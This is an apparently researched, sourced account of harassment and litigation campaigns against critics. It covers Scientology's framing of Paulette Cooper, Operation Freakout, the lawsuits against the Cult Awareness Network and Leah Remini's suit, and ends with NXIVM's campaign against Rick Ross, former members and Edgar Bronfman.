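Around the time of her indictment, Cooper took in a roommate, Jerry Levin, who offered to pay half the rent and walk her dog. He listened for hours while she talked about her case. He also took her to the roof, jumped onto a narrow ledge 33 floors above the street, and urged her to join him, but she stayed where she was. When she later asked him to be a character witness and joked that she hoped he wasn't a Scientologist, he became furious. He left for work that weekend and never returned.

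Six years later she sat beside Marshall in a Washington courthouse and found the reports of an agent who had won her confidence. A few days after the indictment he had written, "We have Mrs. Lovely in a very perplexing position." He passed on what she had told him about her first sexual feelings. On another night, when she talked of suicide, he sympathised with her and then told his superiors that he was laughing inwardly. "Wouldn't this be a great thing for Scientology?" he wrote.

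Marshall doesn't name the agent. The dates and what Cooper confided fit Levin, but Marshall says the man pretended to be in love with Cooper, who describes her friendship with Levin as platonic. The agent was close enough to her to see that she might kill herself, and he reported this to his superiors as good news.

Cooper also suspects Hubbard's estranged son, known as Nibs, who had been working with her on the foreword to a book. She says Roy Wallis, a sociologist then studying Scientology, saw a letter in which Nibs offered his father a "double-agent entrapment". Her account of the letter is second-hand, and even if it is accurate, the letter wouldn't show that anyone accepted the offer.

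### The burglary in Boston

Early in 1975, with the charges still formally pending, Scientologists in Massachusetts stole Cooper's file from the office of Stanley Cath, a psychiatrist who had treated her. One of them, Robert Dardano, later said under oath that four members drove to the office, and a couple of them climbed over a low partition, found the file and walked out.

In *Scientology spies coming forward to spill their guts, then and now*, the historian Owen (2018) uses Dardano's testimony and other documents to reconstruct how the Boston team worked. One section collected information openly from libraries and public records. Another wrote anonymous letters to discredit enemies, wearing plastic gloves and using stolen typewriters that it soon destroyed. A third infiltrated organisations, using lock-picks and surveillance equipment that the church supplied. Every week the team copied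 what it had obtained into a report. The team's commander, Bill Foster, took the report to a more senior official, Deac Finn, who sent it on to Los Angeles and England. Orders came back by word of mouth or in notes that the team destroyed at once.

The Guardian's Office was so pleased with Cooper's file that it sent a commendation, which Foster read aloud. The burglars were supposed to return the file before anyone missed it, but they left it in their shared house for weeks. Then they broke in again and put it back under another patient's name. Cath found out only when Cooper told him that someone had anonymously mailed her parts of it.

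Dardano had left the church and was helping a lawyer who was suing it, so he was not a neutral witness. But *Scientology defectors charge 'dirty tricks' in Boston* (Bradlee, 1983), a *Boston Globe* report, contains some independent support for his account. The FBI had seized a 1976 plan, called Project Owl, to break into Cath's office again for more material on Cooper. Officials at the state attorney general's office and the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, confirmed that people whom Dardano identified as infiltrators had volunteered there.

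Dardano and his friends were unpaid volunteers, but they acted on orders and did not choose their targets. When a Clearwater commissioner asked Dardano how he had justified the thefts, he said he had thought Scientology would "save the planet and free the world".

### Operation Freakout

By the spring of 1976 the charges against Cooper had been dropped and she was criticising Scientology again. On 1 April the Church of Scientology's Information Bureau drew up a new plan, *Operation Freakout* (1976). Its "major target" was to get Cooper "incarcerated in a mental institution or jail" or, failing that, to "hit her so hard that she drops her attacks".

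The original plan had three parts, which the planners called channels:

1. A woman with a voice like Cooper's would telephone Arab consulates in New York, scream obscenities and threaten to bomb them.
2. Somebody would post a written bomb threat to an Arab diplomatic mission in such a way that investigators would trace it to Cooper.
3. A woman dressed as Cooper would go into a laundry near her home, rant in front of the clerk about Arabs and Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, and leave at once. Another member would then report her anonymously to the FBI.

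The planners chose Arab diplomats as the victims because Cooper was Jewish. Her parents had died at Auschwitz and she had a history of supposed bomb threats, so the planners evidently thought the authorities would believe she had turned on the diplomats.

They later added two more channels. In one, an anonymous caller would tell an Arab consulate that Cooper was an Israeli intelligence officer and had been talking about bombing it. In the other, which was close to a repeat of 1972, an agent would get Cooper's fingerprints on a blank sheet of paper, and somebody would type a threat to Kissinger on it and mail it near her home. The draft threat in the Church of Scientology's seized *Operation Freakout* papers opens, "You are a traitor to your people".

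An official who signed himself Randy asked "Dick", presumably Weigand, to approve one of the extra channels. He used the Guardian's Office's standard request form, which had spaces to mark "approved" or "disapproved". Under "situation", Randy wrote that Cooper had still not been finally dealt with. He expected the new channel to work alongside the others because "The FBI already think she really did do the bomb threats". This is the second document in which an official implies that Cooper did not make the earlier threats.

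Under the plan, the national operations staff would handle overall planning and solve any problems, and the New York Information Bureau would find the people and carry the plan out. Much of the legwork was assigned to "FSMs", or field staff members, drawn from the wider membership. One had to look like Cooper and train for the part. Others were to get to know Cooper, find out what coat she wore and how she did her hair, and bring back a piece of her clothing if possible. Somebody had to buy a cheap coat like hers, somebody else had to find a laundry where the staff didn't know her, and a lookout would wait outside her building on the day to see what she was wearing. The planners set "no special requirements" beyond security for the member who was to make a telephone call.

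Most of these errands were harmless in themselves, so the planners could use members who would never have agreed to the whole scheme. A member could buy a coat or describe a stranger's haircut without knowing that the purpose was to put Cooper in prison, just as the man Taverna knew had collected fingerprints without being told why. The impersonator and the officials in Los Angeles, however, would have known that the impersonation was a crime.

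The Guardian's Office never carried out Operation Freakout. Lane gives no reason, but the timing suggests that the plan had become too dangerous. It depended on feeding false reports to the FBI, and ten weeks after the date on the plan, the FBI caught two of the office's agents in Washington, leaving the office facing a criminal investigation.

The lawsuits gave the church part of what it wanted. On 5 December 1976, just before a trial in Los Angeles, Cooper settled five of them. The church paid what her lawyer called a "substantial sum" towards her legal costs. She signed a 15-page statement that passages of her book were wrong or misleading, and promised not to discuss it publicly. Church spokesmen later cited the statement as proof that she was unreliable. When a newspaper wrote about her in April 1978, the church sued her for breaking the agreement, although she had been travelling in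 Europe and the reporter couldn't reach her. Her lawyer replied that she had signed under duress.

### How the files came to light

An investigation into a separate campaign, Operation Snow White, exposed all this. The Guardian's Office began the campaign in 1973 to obtain government files on Scientology. In a letter that November, Kember told Heldt that the office already had some "illegally obtained" documents about Interpol, the international police organisation. She also wanted Interpol's files on Hubbard, and added, "I leave you to work out how." Over the next few years, agents took jobs in the Internal Revenue Service and the Justice Department, bugged a meeting of tax lawyers, and burgled a series of government offices.

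On 11 June 1976 FBI agents stopped Meisner and another operative, Gerald Wolfe, in the federal courthouse in Washington. The two operatives were carrying false IRS identity cards. According to an FBI affidavit, Scientologists had originally made the cards for an operation against Robert Snyder, a radio host in Florida who criticised the church. The Guardian's Office invented a cover story and hid Meisner, eventually under guard. He escaped and gave himself up to the FBI in June 1977.

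In July, FBI agents searched Scientology's offices in Los Angeles and Washington and took tens of thousands of documents, including a folder marked "PC Freakout". Other offices began destroying their files. Warren Friske, who kept the most sensitive files in Boston, said in an affidavit that he hid papers on Cooper behind a false wall and later destroyed them on orders. The FBI had also seized instructions to burn documents within a minute of a raid rather than shred them, because investigators can piece shredded paper together. The surviving files on Cooper are therefore probably only part of what the Guardian's Office wrote about her.

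A grand jury indicted eleven Scientologists in August 1978. Nine of them, including Mary Sue Hubbard, Heldt and Weigand, accepted the stipulation, and on 26 October 1979 Judge Charles Richey found them guilty of offences that included theft of government documents and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Heldt and Weigand each received four years. An American jury convicted the other two, Kember and her deputy for information, Morris Budlong, in 1980 after their extradition from England.

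None of the eleven convictions was for anything done to Cooper. The Washington case concerned crimes against government agencies, and a separate grand jury in New York was investigating the bomb threats in 1978. The Washington prosecutors did write, in a sentencing memorandum footnote that Cooper quotes, that the church had "criminally framed" her with fake bomb threats. This is the closest thing to an official finding, and it came from the department that had once prosecuted her, but no court tested it.

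Richey released the seized files in November 1979, over the church's objections. One spokesman told Gordon that people should bear in mind how much Cooper had secretly worked with the FBI against the church. Another official said the church did not condone what had happened to her.

### A rogue unit?

Scientology has blamed these crimes on people acting without permission, but not always on the same people. In 1983 the Boston church's lawyer told Bradlee it appeared "quite clear" that Dardano and Friske had acted without authorisation. Ten years later, in its application for tax exemption, the Church of Scientology acknowledged "GO criminality" and said it had "rooted out and condemned" such activity by disbanding the Guardian's Office. Miscavige gave the same account in his 1994 sworn statement.

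The first explanation, that members acted on their own, is wrong. Members sent weekly reports to headquarters and received commendations for burglary, and Operation Freakout assigned tasks to named posts in two cities. Friske said that some of the evidence for this explanation came from affidavits that a representative from Los Angeles travelled round the country collecting after the 1977 raid. In them, members swore that they had acted alone. Dardano signed one to protect the church, and Friske called the claim that members had acted alone "a total fabrication".

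The second explanation is better. The Guardian's Office kept its secrets from most Scientologists. Casey Kelley, a former member who had turned against the church, told the Clearwater hearings that the average member knew nothing of the secret operations and dismissed reports of them as newspaper sensation. The Guardian's Office also had friction with the Sea Org, from which Miscavige came. When Foster feared in 1975 that the church would disown him, he turned to a Sea Org officer, Scott Mayer, who smuggled him into Canada. The Guardian's Office was furious.

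But a rogue unit operates outside its superiors' control, and this one reported to the founder's wife. She agreed to a stipulation that she ran it and that her husband ranked above her. Its staff learned burglary in official courses, and its approach to critics followed Hubbard's letters about attacking them. Mayer's rescue of Foster also shows that at least one senior officer outside the department knew what kind of work it did.

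It is unclear how much Hubbard himself knew about Cooper. The stipulation describes him as supervisor because of his position, but the Cooper papers that reporters and Lane describe link the operations to Weigand, Heldt and Kember and include no order from Hubbard to frame her. The evidence suggests that Scientology's leadership created and directed the department that did this to her, while Hubbard's personal part in it remains unproved. It is also unclear how much disbanding the office changed. Friske said he was still working on campaigns against a psychiatrist and a lawyer in 1981 and 1982, after the leaders' convictions.

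### The settlement and Cooper's later account

By 1983 Cooper had three suits pending against the church, all of which were settled in the mid-1980s. The church's tax application lists her Boston suit with dozens of others that ended in dismissal or settlement. No jury ever heard her case, so the evidence that she was framed was never tested at trial the way Allard's and Wollersheim's evidence was. Settlements of that period also silenced witnesses. When the journalist Tony Ortega phoned Dardano in 2018 to ask for an interview, Dardano said he didn't believe he could give one and mentioned the settlement of a lawsuit in the 1980s.

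The documents support the main claim of Cooper's story, which she tells most fully in her memoir, but some details have changed over fifty years. Marshall reported in 1980 that she had passed a lie-detector test. In the memoir she says that she failed one, after an examiner had shouted at her for fifteen minutes, but passed the truth-serum examination. The later version is less flattering to her and probably more reliable. She still thinks the woman with the clipboard is the most likely source of the fingerprint, and she has never found out who "Margie Shepherd" was.

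## Court dockets: Scientology's lawsuits and protests against critics

The Guardian's Office hid its operations against Cooper, but lawsuits are public. Each has a docket, the court's list of filings, which shows who sued whom and how the case ended. Outsiders can therefore count Scientology's lawsuits, though those who have tried seldom agree on the total.

In one of the earliest counts, published in his 1971 report, Foster found that Scientology had brought 29 libel actions in the English courts between 1966 and 1970, or about one every two months. Many were dormant, meaning that Scientology had started the case and then not pursued it.

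Leaving a case dormant costs a claimant almost nothing. The newspaper he sued could still have to pay damages, so its lawyers will probably advise it to print nothing more on the subject until the case is over. A claimant who wanted a court to clear his name would normally press for a trial. Foster's count therefore fits an effort to keep newspapers quiet better than an effort to win, though some claimants may have come to doubt their evidence.

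### The Internal Revenue Service

Scientology's largest court campaign was against the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which withdrew the Church of Scientology of California's federal tax exemption in 1967. Over the next 26 years, church bodies sued the IRS repeatedly, and individual members reportedly filed about 2,000 suits of their own.

The members wanted to deduct what they paid for auditing from their taxable income as charitable gifts, and they complained that the IRS let members of other religions deduct similar payments, such as pew rent. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hernandez v. Commissioner* (1989) because they had received a service in return for their payments. A taxpayer who disputes a bill in Tax Court is formally the one who sues, so some of the two thousand suits may reflect only how many deductions the IRS refused.

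The best evidence of coordination is in the church's settlement with the IRS, which stayed secret until the *Wall Street Journal* published its terms in 1997. The IRS recognised the church and its affiliates as tax-exempt on 1 October 1993. The church had paid $12.5 million and agreed to drop its suits and to stop helping other people sue the agency over earlier claims, which strongly suggests it had been helping them.

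No judge ordered the exemption, and the members' main argument had already failed in the Supreme Court. *Scientology and Litigation the Real Truth*, on Mike Rinder's Blog, says the church boasts of bringing the Justice Department "to its knees" by filing more suits against the government than the department's lawyers could handle. If Rinder reports the boast accurately, the church thinks the number of suits mattered more than their merit. But Rinder had become one of the church's best-known opponents. The IRS also had a long application from the church to consider, so the exemption may have had ordinary grounds too.

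### The Cult Awareness Network

The Cult Awareness Network (CAN) was a much weaker opponent. This charity near Chicago had grown out of a 1970s parents' group and gave callers information about groups it considered destructive. In *Did Scientology Strike Back?*, an investigation for *American Lawyer* magazine, Hansen (1997) reported that CAN had a budget of about $300,000 a year and answered roughly 20,000 requests.

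Starting in 1991, the Cult Awareness Network (CAN) received hundreds of letters from Scientologists demanding to join. They then began to sue, nearly all claiming that CAN had discriminated against their religion by refusing them membership or a place at its annual conference. In October 1992 they filed 20 suits within 48 hours, according to Christianity Today's *Cult Awareness Network Scientologists Sue Critics*.

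Estimates of the number of suits against CAN range from 21 to about 50. CAN later sued the church for malicious prosecution. In *Cult Awareness v. Church of Scientology*, the Illinois Supreme Court's opinion in that case, Freeman (1997) summarised CAN's complaint as covering 21 suits between January 1992 and July 1993. *Anti-Cult Group*, a news report on the same litigation, gives "at least 24". Maxwell (1994), in *Scientology*, reported CAN's claim that it and its local affiliates had faced more than 45 legal cases since 1991. Hansen's figure is about 50. The lower numbers probably leave out the affiliates.

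The church's representatives at first described the suits as the members' own. Mary Anne Ahmad, who spoke for the church in Illinois, told Christianity Today that she didn't know whether the church was involved. Many of the complaints had identical wording, which she said was because the claimants had consulted the same lawyers. Most of the claimants had used one Los Angeles firm, Bowles & Moxon. Kendrick Moxon, a partner there and a Scientologist who had once worked in the Guardian's Office, told Hansen that the claimants had come to him for his expertise and that the complaints were alike because CAN had harmed them all in the same way.

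Other evidence suggests that the suits were organised. Eric Lieberman, the lawyer defending the church against CAN, admitted to Hansen that the church had helped to fund and coordinate them, though he denied any grand strategy. Daniel Leipold, who defended CAN in about three dozen of the suits, questioned claimants under oath and found that some had not applied to join before they sued. Others, he said, did not know who was paying their lawyers. Lieberman's admission is the stronger evidence, because he had reason to keep quiet about the funding, whereas Leipold was CAN's advocate. Some of the members who signed the complaints may have been genuinely angry at being turned away, but they did not organise the campaign alone.

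CAN claimed that it never lost one of these suits. Several courts ruled that a nonprofit group could choose its members because it was not a "public accommodation", the legal term for a business or office that must serve everyone. By 1996 CAN had won at least 15 judgments, including awards of legal costs from suits like these.

CAN's record was not quite perfect, however. In 1992 a California court ordered it to admit eight Scientologists to its conference, and Maxwell notes that other claimants dropped their suits after CAN let them join. CAN counted withdrawals among the suits that had ended in its favour, although these claimants had got what they sued for.

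CAN had to pay for its defence even when it won. Its insurers dropped it in 1993, after which its legal bills ran to about $10,000 a month, a rate that would have taken 40% of its usual budget. Cynthia Kisser, its executive director, told Hansen that donors were reluctant to give money that would go to lawyers. She said CAN was bankrupt on paper by January 1994.

That month Bowles & Moxon also brought a suit for Jason Scott, who was a Pentecostal Christian, not a Scientologist. In 1991, when Scott was 18, his mother had hired a "deprogrammer", someone who tries to argue a person out of a religious group, often by force. Three men handcuffed Scott, taped his mouth, drove him to a beach house and held him there for five days. A CAN volunteer had referred his mother to the deprogrammer, but CAN argued that its policy forbade involuntary deprogramming and that its leaders had not known of the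 referral.

In September 1995 the jury found CAN liable along with the kidnappers and awarded Scott $4.875 million in all. Hansen put CAN's share at $1.875 million, but The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999) puts it at $1.08 million. Even the lower figure was more than three years of CAN's income. CAN filed for bankruptcy in October 1995 and went into liquidation the following June. The US Supreme Court let the award stand in 1999.

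The earlier suits contributed to this defeat. CAN's trial lawyer said it could not afford an expert witness, or to fly more than one or two board members to Seattle. It is hard to say whether a better defence would have changed the verdict. The case involved a kidnapped teenager, and one juror told Hansen that the jury wanted to hold CAN accountable even though some of them doubted that its leaders knew of the referral. Moxon therefore had some grounds for saying that CAN had "killed itself".

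Scott told Hansen that an associate from Bowles & Moxon had called him unasked and talked of millions of dollars, and that he later felt like a pawn in Scientology's game. Moxon said Scott knew about the firm's litigation against CAN and had hired the firm for that reason.

Steven Hayes, a Scientologist and lawyer, outbid Kisser at the liquidation auction in October 1996 and bought CAN's name, help-line number and rights to those 15 judgments for $20,000. He said friends had given him the money, and he denied that the church controlled the new CAN, which had two Scientologists on its board of five.

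The old CAN won once more in September 1997, when the Illinois Supreme Court revived its malicious prosecution suit against the church and Moxon's old firm. Lower courts had dismissed the suit because most of the church members' suits against CAN had ended without a ruling on the facts. Chief Justice Freeman rejected that rule because it let someone file a frivolous suit, withdraw it before judgment and escape any penalty. At that stage the judges had to assume that CAN's allegations were true, so the decision does not prove them. By then the bankrupt CAN no longer controlled its own affairs. In April 1997 Scott had sold his judgment against it for $25,000 to Gary Beeny, a Scientologist whom Moxon represented. That made Beeny CAN's largest creditor and gave him leverage over its remaining property, including the revived suit.

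### Time magazine

CAN's leaders wondered whether a May 1991 *Time* cover story had provoked the campaign against them. The story, by Richard Behar, called Scientology a "cult of greed" and quoted Kisser. The church sued *Time* for libel, as *Anti-Cult Agency Loses Libel Suit* mentions, and sought $416 million. The plaintiff was the Church of Scientology International itself, so there is no doubt about who was behind this suit.

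A public figure who sues for libel in the United States has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. The church couldn't prove this, and a federal judge in New York dismissed the last of its claims in 1996. An appeals court upheld the result in 2001. Neither decision means that everything in the article was true, because a reporter who believes a false story does not act with actual malice.

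*Time*'s defence reportedly cost several million dollars. As a large media company, *Time* could afford that, and it kept the article in print and fought for nearly a decade. Cooper's publisher had faced far smaller bills twenty years earlier and withdrew her book. The actual malice standard protected both publishers in principle, but it helped *Time* much more because *Time* could afford to argue its case in court.

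### Pickets and letters: Stephen Kent

Scientologists have also pressured critics without suing them. Kent, the Alberta sociologist who analysed Scientology's policy letters, described his own experience in *Statement to solicitor Ms. Julia Noble describing “fair game” tactics* (Kent, 1998). In 1997 he had spoken about Scientology to a commission of the German parliament and at a conference in Bonn. That September, local Scientologists picketed his university while thousands of students were registering for classes. They returned within days and handed out a leaflet that likened him to two notorious Canadian antisemites.

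Yvette Shank, a local Scientologist, wrote to the university's president, calling Kent's views dangerous and asking for a review. A vice-president replied that academics were free to express controversial ideas. Shank then accused Kent, on a radio programme broadcast in Alberta's two largest cities, of saying in newspapers that cults were like pornography, "easy to spot but hard to define". Kent challenged her on air to produce the quotation, and by his account she never did. The following June, the church's magazine *Freedom* ran an attack on him as an insert in newspapers in Edmonton and Toronto.

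Shank may have organised the pickets herself, and Kent cites no instruction to her. But the church published the *Freedom* insert, which repeated the leaflet's comparison of Kent to Ernst Zündel, a Holocaust denier. This suggests that the local members and the magazine were at least sharing material.

All this comes from Kent's own account. He had publicly called Scientology totalitarian, and a religious group is entitled to picket, leaflet and complain about a man who says that. He mentions no lawsuit against him. He filed notices warning that he might sue for libel over the *Freedom* article, which took perhaps 60 hours to prepare and cost at least $6,000. He also installed security systems at his home and office, and wrote that his main feeling was dread. But he kept publishing, and gave an Alberta court an expert statement supporting a police officer who was suing a prominent Scientologist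 and several Scientology organisations. His university's refusal to act on Shank's letter no doubt helped him continue.

### Leah Remini

In the most prominent current case, a critic, the American actress Leah Remini, is suing the church. She publicly left Scientology in 2013 after more than 35 years as a member and then presented a television series about it. She filed the suit in August 2023 against Miscavige, the Church of Scientology International and the Religious Technology Center, another church body.

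Leah Remini sued the Church of Scientology International, and the trial judge set out her allegations in a ruling on the church's request to strike much of her complaint (Hammock, 2024, *Leah Remini v. Church of Scientology International*). Remini says the church hired investigators to follow her and had surveillance equipment fitted to a neighbour's house. She says it enlisted dozens of current and former Scientologists to denounce her in videos, and ran Twitter accounts that accused her of abusing her daughter. She also alleges that it pressed companies, including the broadcaster iHeartMedia, to stop working with her. She made nine legal claims, including harassment, stalking, interference with her contracts and defamation.

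The church replied that it was exercising free speech and invoked California's anti-SLAPP law. Under that law, a judge first decides whether a claim arises from speech on a matter of public interest. If it does, the claimant must show that the claim has at least minimal merit. The church's lawyers argued that Remini was a public figure who had spent years vilifying Scientology, so its responses to her concerned a public issue. Remini called them personal attacks.

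The law exists largely to protect critics from powerful claimants, and here a powerful organisation used it against a critic. The church's argument still had some merit, because Remini was asking a court to make it pay for what it had published, and some of that was opinion. In March 2024 Hammock granted the motion in part. Courthouse News reported that he struck most of the complaint, and the church's spokeswoman called the ruling "a resounding victory for the Church and free speech".

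Both sides appealed. On 31 July 2026 the appeal judges struck more of Remini's defamation allegations but let most of her case continue. In *California Supreme Court denies Leah Remini’s request to formally publish appeal victory*, Ortega (2026) quotes their remark that her evidence "tends to demonstrate an established pattern and practice of deliberate attacks". Ortega, who has covered the church critically for years, treats this as historic. The remark is not a finding, because judges at this stage accept the claimant's evidence as true. The ruling is also unpublished, so lawyers cannot cite it in other cases, and in October the California Supreme Court denied Remini's request to publish it.

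Accounts differ on which of Remini's claims remain. Remini said in November 2026 that eight of nine did, while Ortega has written that seven of eight did. Audacy's *Judge leaves parts of Leah Remini Scientology suit intact* reported in 2024 that Judge Hammock had rejected the stalking claims because Remini had not shown a credible threat, but Ortega lists stalking among the remaining allegations.

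On 20 November 2026 the church asked the court to make Remini pay its legal costs, arguing that it had prevailed on the anti-SLAPP motion. *Here's Scientology's court motion asking $2 million in fees from Leah Remini* (Ortega, 2026) reproduces the motion, in which the Church of Scientology International seeks $2,044,375. *Church of Scientology Wants Leah Remini to Pay More Than $2 Million* (Macke, 2026) reports a figure of $2.5 million, which probably includes a separate request from the Religious Technology Center. The church's lawyers say they removed almost 70 allegedly defamatory statements and 15 allegations about boycotts from the case, and that the law does not let a judge refuse them their fees.

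An anonymous appeals lawyer who writes for Ortega's newsletter disagrees. In *Our expert explains why Scientology’s motion for $2 million from Leah Remini* (Ortega, 2026), he distinguishes a claim, which is a legal right to compensation, from an allegation, which is a fact offered to support it. Remini lost many allegations but, by his count, only one minor claim, so he thinks the church did not prevail. He is openly partisan, but his distinction is sensible. Still, removing 70 statements from a defamation case is a real gain for the defendant, because the jury can no longer award damages for them.

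The judge will hear the motion on 15 January 2027. No jury has heard Remini's evidence yet, so the harassment remains an allegation. A similar suit is moving towards trial. Bloomberg Law's *Scientology’s Bids to Dismiss Masterson Suit Fails on Appeal* (2026) reports that women who accused the actor Danny Masterson of sexual assault can pursue most of their stalking and emotional distress claims against the church.

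### The church's defence of its record

The church says it goes to court to protect its members' rights. Elliot Abelson, its general counsel in the 1990s, told Hansen that Scientology had been under attack for years and that its policy was to "aggressively protect itself". Parts of the record support him. The IRS eventually granted the exemption, a California court found that CAN should admit eight Scientologists, and a CAN volunteer had sent a worried mother to a man whose assistants then kidnapped her son. The Seattle Times' *Scientologist Buys Bankrupt Cult-Fighting Organization* (1996) also notes that CAN's association with criminals had left it open to attack.

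But the lawsuits did badly in court. *Time* won outright, the members' suits against CAN mostly failed or were withdrawn, and many of the English libel actions were unsuccessful. The church and its members gained much more from the effects of suing. CAN went bankrupt, Cooper's publisher gave up her book, and the IRS settled after winning the central legal argument. If the church had cared mainly about winning in court, it would probably have changed its methods.

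A poor win rate does not prove bad faith, because sincere people also lose lawsuits. *Anti-Cult Agency Loses Libel Suit* reports one such loss by CAN's own side. The record is also incomplete, since Rinder says that many people who sued the church received substantial settlements on condition that they never disclosed the outcome. No comparable tally exists for other churches of similar size and wealth, so nobody can say how unusual Scientology's figures are. Hubbard's advice to sue in order to harass is better evidence of motive than any count, but it is evidence of the leadership's motive, not of each member's. A member who sued CAN in 1992 because it had turned him away may never have thought about bankrupting it.

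Dockets also leave out people who decided not to speak. CAN's files filled almost 300 boxes and named hundreds of people who had complained about various groups. The new owners of CAN's name offered $75,000 for the files. CAN's former leaders protested that a sale would expose those people to harassment, and a judge agreed to return the files to the former leaders, though Moxon appealed. By then, a worried parent who called CAN's old number about a child in Scientology would reach an organisation whose newsletter had recently praised the church, and nobody knows how many parents hung up or never called.

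## Trial evidence and a judge's findings: NXIVM's campaign against its critics

There is little doubt about who paid for NXIVM's campaign, whereas outsiders took years to establish that the Church of Scientology had helped to pay for its members' suits against the Cult Awareness Network. Prosecutors obtained Clare Bronfman's emails and an invoice in her name, witnesses at Keith Raniere's 2019 trial described her role, and Judge Garaufis published his findings on 30 September 2020, the day he sentenced her. Many of the findings rest on her own messages. The jury's verdict against Raniere, which met the stricter criminal standard of proof, also covers a few of the same events.

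### The long fight with Rick Ross

NXIVM's longest court fight was with Rick Ross, who runs an American website about cults. He had been the deprogrammer in the Jason Scott case, which helped to bankrupt the Cult Awareness Network. In 2003 he published reports in which mental health professionals quoted and criticised NXIVM's course manual. A former participant had supplied the manual despite having signed a promise to keep it secret. NXIVM sued for copyright infringement in *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* and asked for an immediate order to take the quotations down.

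American copyright law lets people quote a protected work without permission if the quotation is "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the quotation, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. It counted against Ross that the manual was unpublished and that he had it only because somebody had broken a promise. In 2004 a federal appeals court in New York still refused to order the quotations taken down, mainly because Ross had used them for criticism. The judges accepted that such reports might drive customers away from NXIVM, but copyright law offers no remedy for that kind of loss. It protects a seller against copies that replace the original, and reading criticism of the course was not a substitute for taking it.

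The ruling dealt only with the immediate order, so NXIVM could still pursue its claims, and the litigation lasted more than a decade. Meanwhile, Bronfman tried to have Ross prosecuted. In late 2008 she wrote to Stephen Herbits, a friend of her father's who she believed had political connections, and asked whether criminal indictments were possible. In one email that Garaufis quotes, she wrote that the "Ross camp" needed "to be fearful" and that the thought of criminal charges might help. In another, she hoped Herbits would "rapidly facilitate" Ross's indictment and conviction. Herbits testified that she also asked him to approach the attorneys general of New York and New Jersey.

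People who believe they have seen a crime may properly report it, even to someone with influence. Bronfman's emails are damaging because she explained that the charges were meant to make Ross and his allies feel afraid, back down and repair the harm she thought they had done. Garaufis mentions no prosecutor who acted on her request.

Michael Weniger, an FBI agent, testified that Bronfman had also given "upwards of $400,000" to Canaprobe, a Canadian company, to spy on Raniere's enemies. The evidence included a March 2009 invoice that listed "Rick Ross" as the subject and Bronfman as the customer.

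Raniere himself was responsible for the worst conduct in the Ross litigation. NXIVM had to hand over videotapes in discovery, and Mark Vicente, a senior member, altered them or had them altered on Raniere's instructions. Vicente testified that he knew the deleted passages would have hurt NXIVM's case and understood that altering the tapes was illegal. The jury found that Raniere had joined a conspiracy to alter records for an official proceeding, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that finding on appeal in *United States v. Raniere* (2022). The tampering is the best-proved fact about NXIVM's lawsuits against critics. Raniere may still have believed that Ross had wronged him, but he was unwilling to let a court decide the case on the unaltered tapes.

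CultNews, Ross's own news site, reports that Judge Hayden of the federal court in New Jersey dismissed all of NXIVM's claims against him. Part of the case continued after that. NXIVM had hired the investigation firm Interfor to look into Ross, and by 2006 Interfor was also involved in the litigation. RadarOnline's *More Trouble For NXIVM! Allison Mack’s Cult Ordered To Pay $1.3M* (2019) reports that a judge ruled for Interfor against NXIVM on 26 August 2019. NXIVM had closed the year before, so Interfor may never have collected the money.

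### Former members and reporters

Ross had experience of lawsuits, but many of NXIVM's other opponents were former members, and some had been Raniere's girlfriends. Barbara Bouchey, a financial planner who had been his girlfriend and a member of NXIVM's board, left in 2009. She says she spent eight years and $700,000 on the legal fight that followed. That sum is about 18 times Keating and colleagues' median cost of defeating one weak defamation suit, though Bouchey was dealing with a series of cases. Garaufis made no finding on her figures.

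Toni Natalie, another former girlfriend, makes similar claims in a civil suit against Raniere and the Bronfmans. She alleges that Clare Bronfman repeatedly filed baseless criminal complaints against her, and that Raniere, Clare and Clare's sister Sara intervened in her bankruptcy with a series of actions that the court dismissed on the merits.

One woman told Garaufis that Bronfman and Raniere had pushed her hard to sue her mother, who was speaking publicly about NXIVM. In May 2017 Bronfman emailed a Mexican lawyer photographs of three of Raniere's former partners, with notes that seemed designed to help someone recognise them. Prosecutors said all three had become outspoken critics. Garaufis admitted that the record did not show why Bronfman wanted the lawyer to identify them, but he found it "hard to imagine an innocuous explanation". This is one of his weaker inferences, because nobody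 established what the lawyer did with the pictures.

NXIVM also sued five people, two of them journalists, for allegedly hacking into its computers to get client lists and other private material. One of the journalists was Suzanna Andrews, who had written "The Heiresses and the Cult", an investigation of the Bronfman sisters' ties to NXIVM, for *Vanity Fair* in November 2010. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2015, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Judge Tosses NXIVM Hacking Lawsuit*. Andrews's lawyer had called the suit retaliation for legally protected newsgathering. The dismissal didn't settle whether somebody had entered NXIVM's system without permission, and a company is entitled to sue over a real break-in. But a hacking claim, unlike a libel claim, lets the claimant pursue a reporter without having to show that anything in her article was false.

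The plaintiffs in the civil suit that Natalie joined have alleged that NXIVM's side employed 50 to 60 lawyers from some 30 firms. That number is believable for an organisation with so many cases in progress, but no court has tested it, and the plaintiffs are seeking damages.

### Spyware on a father's computer

NXIVM's leaders themselves broke into an opponent's computer. In October 2003 *Forbes* quoted Edgar Bronfman, Clare's father, calling NXIVM a "cult". Raniere then regarded him as an enemy and told a follower, whom Garaufis calls Jane Doe 4, that it would be good to have access to Edgar's email.

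Jane Doe 4 testified at the trial that she gave Clare Bronfman a file that would infect a computer when opened. Clare emailed it to her father several times, but he never opened it. Clare then plugged a USB drive into his computer and ran the program herself. From then on, Jane Doe 4 read his email regularly, mostly at Raniere's request.

Clare Bronfman's lawyers called the episode "unproven" and a mere "family dispute". Garaufis believed Jane Doe 4 and said the episode stopped being a family matter once Clare let outsiders who considered her father an enemy read his messages. Raniere's jury had also believed the story, under the higher standard of proof required at trial, and found Raniere responsible for identity theft against Edgar Bronfman. The jury did not decide whether Clare was guilty, because she was not on trial.

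Money did not matter much here, because a daughter could get at her father's computer in a way that no hired detective could. Raniere used both her fortune and her access to her father.

### The letter of September 2017

The clearest evidence of how Raniere and Bronfman worked together is a set of emails from two days in September 2017. DOS, Raniere's secret society, had begun to break up that June, when DOS member Sarah Edmondson's husband publicly confronted Lauren Salzman about it. Women then wrote to Salzman asking for their collateral back because they feared someone would expose their nude photographs. Salzman forwarded the requests to Bronfman, who, she testified, "was heading up our legal initiatives". By September, Raniere knew that the *New York Times* was preparing an article.

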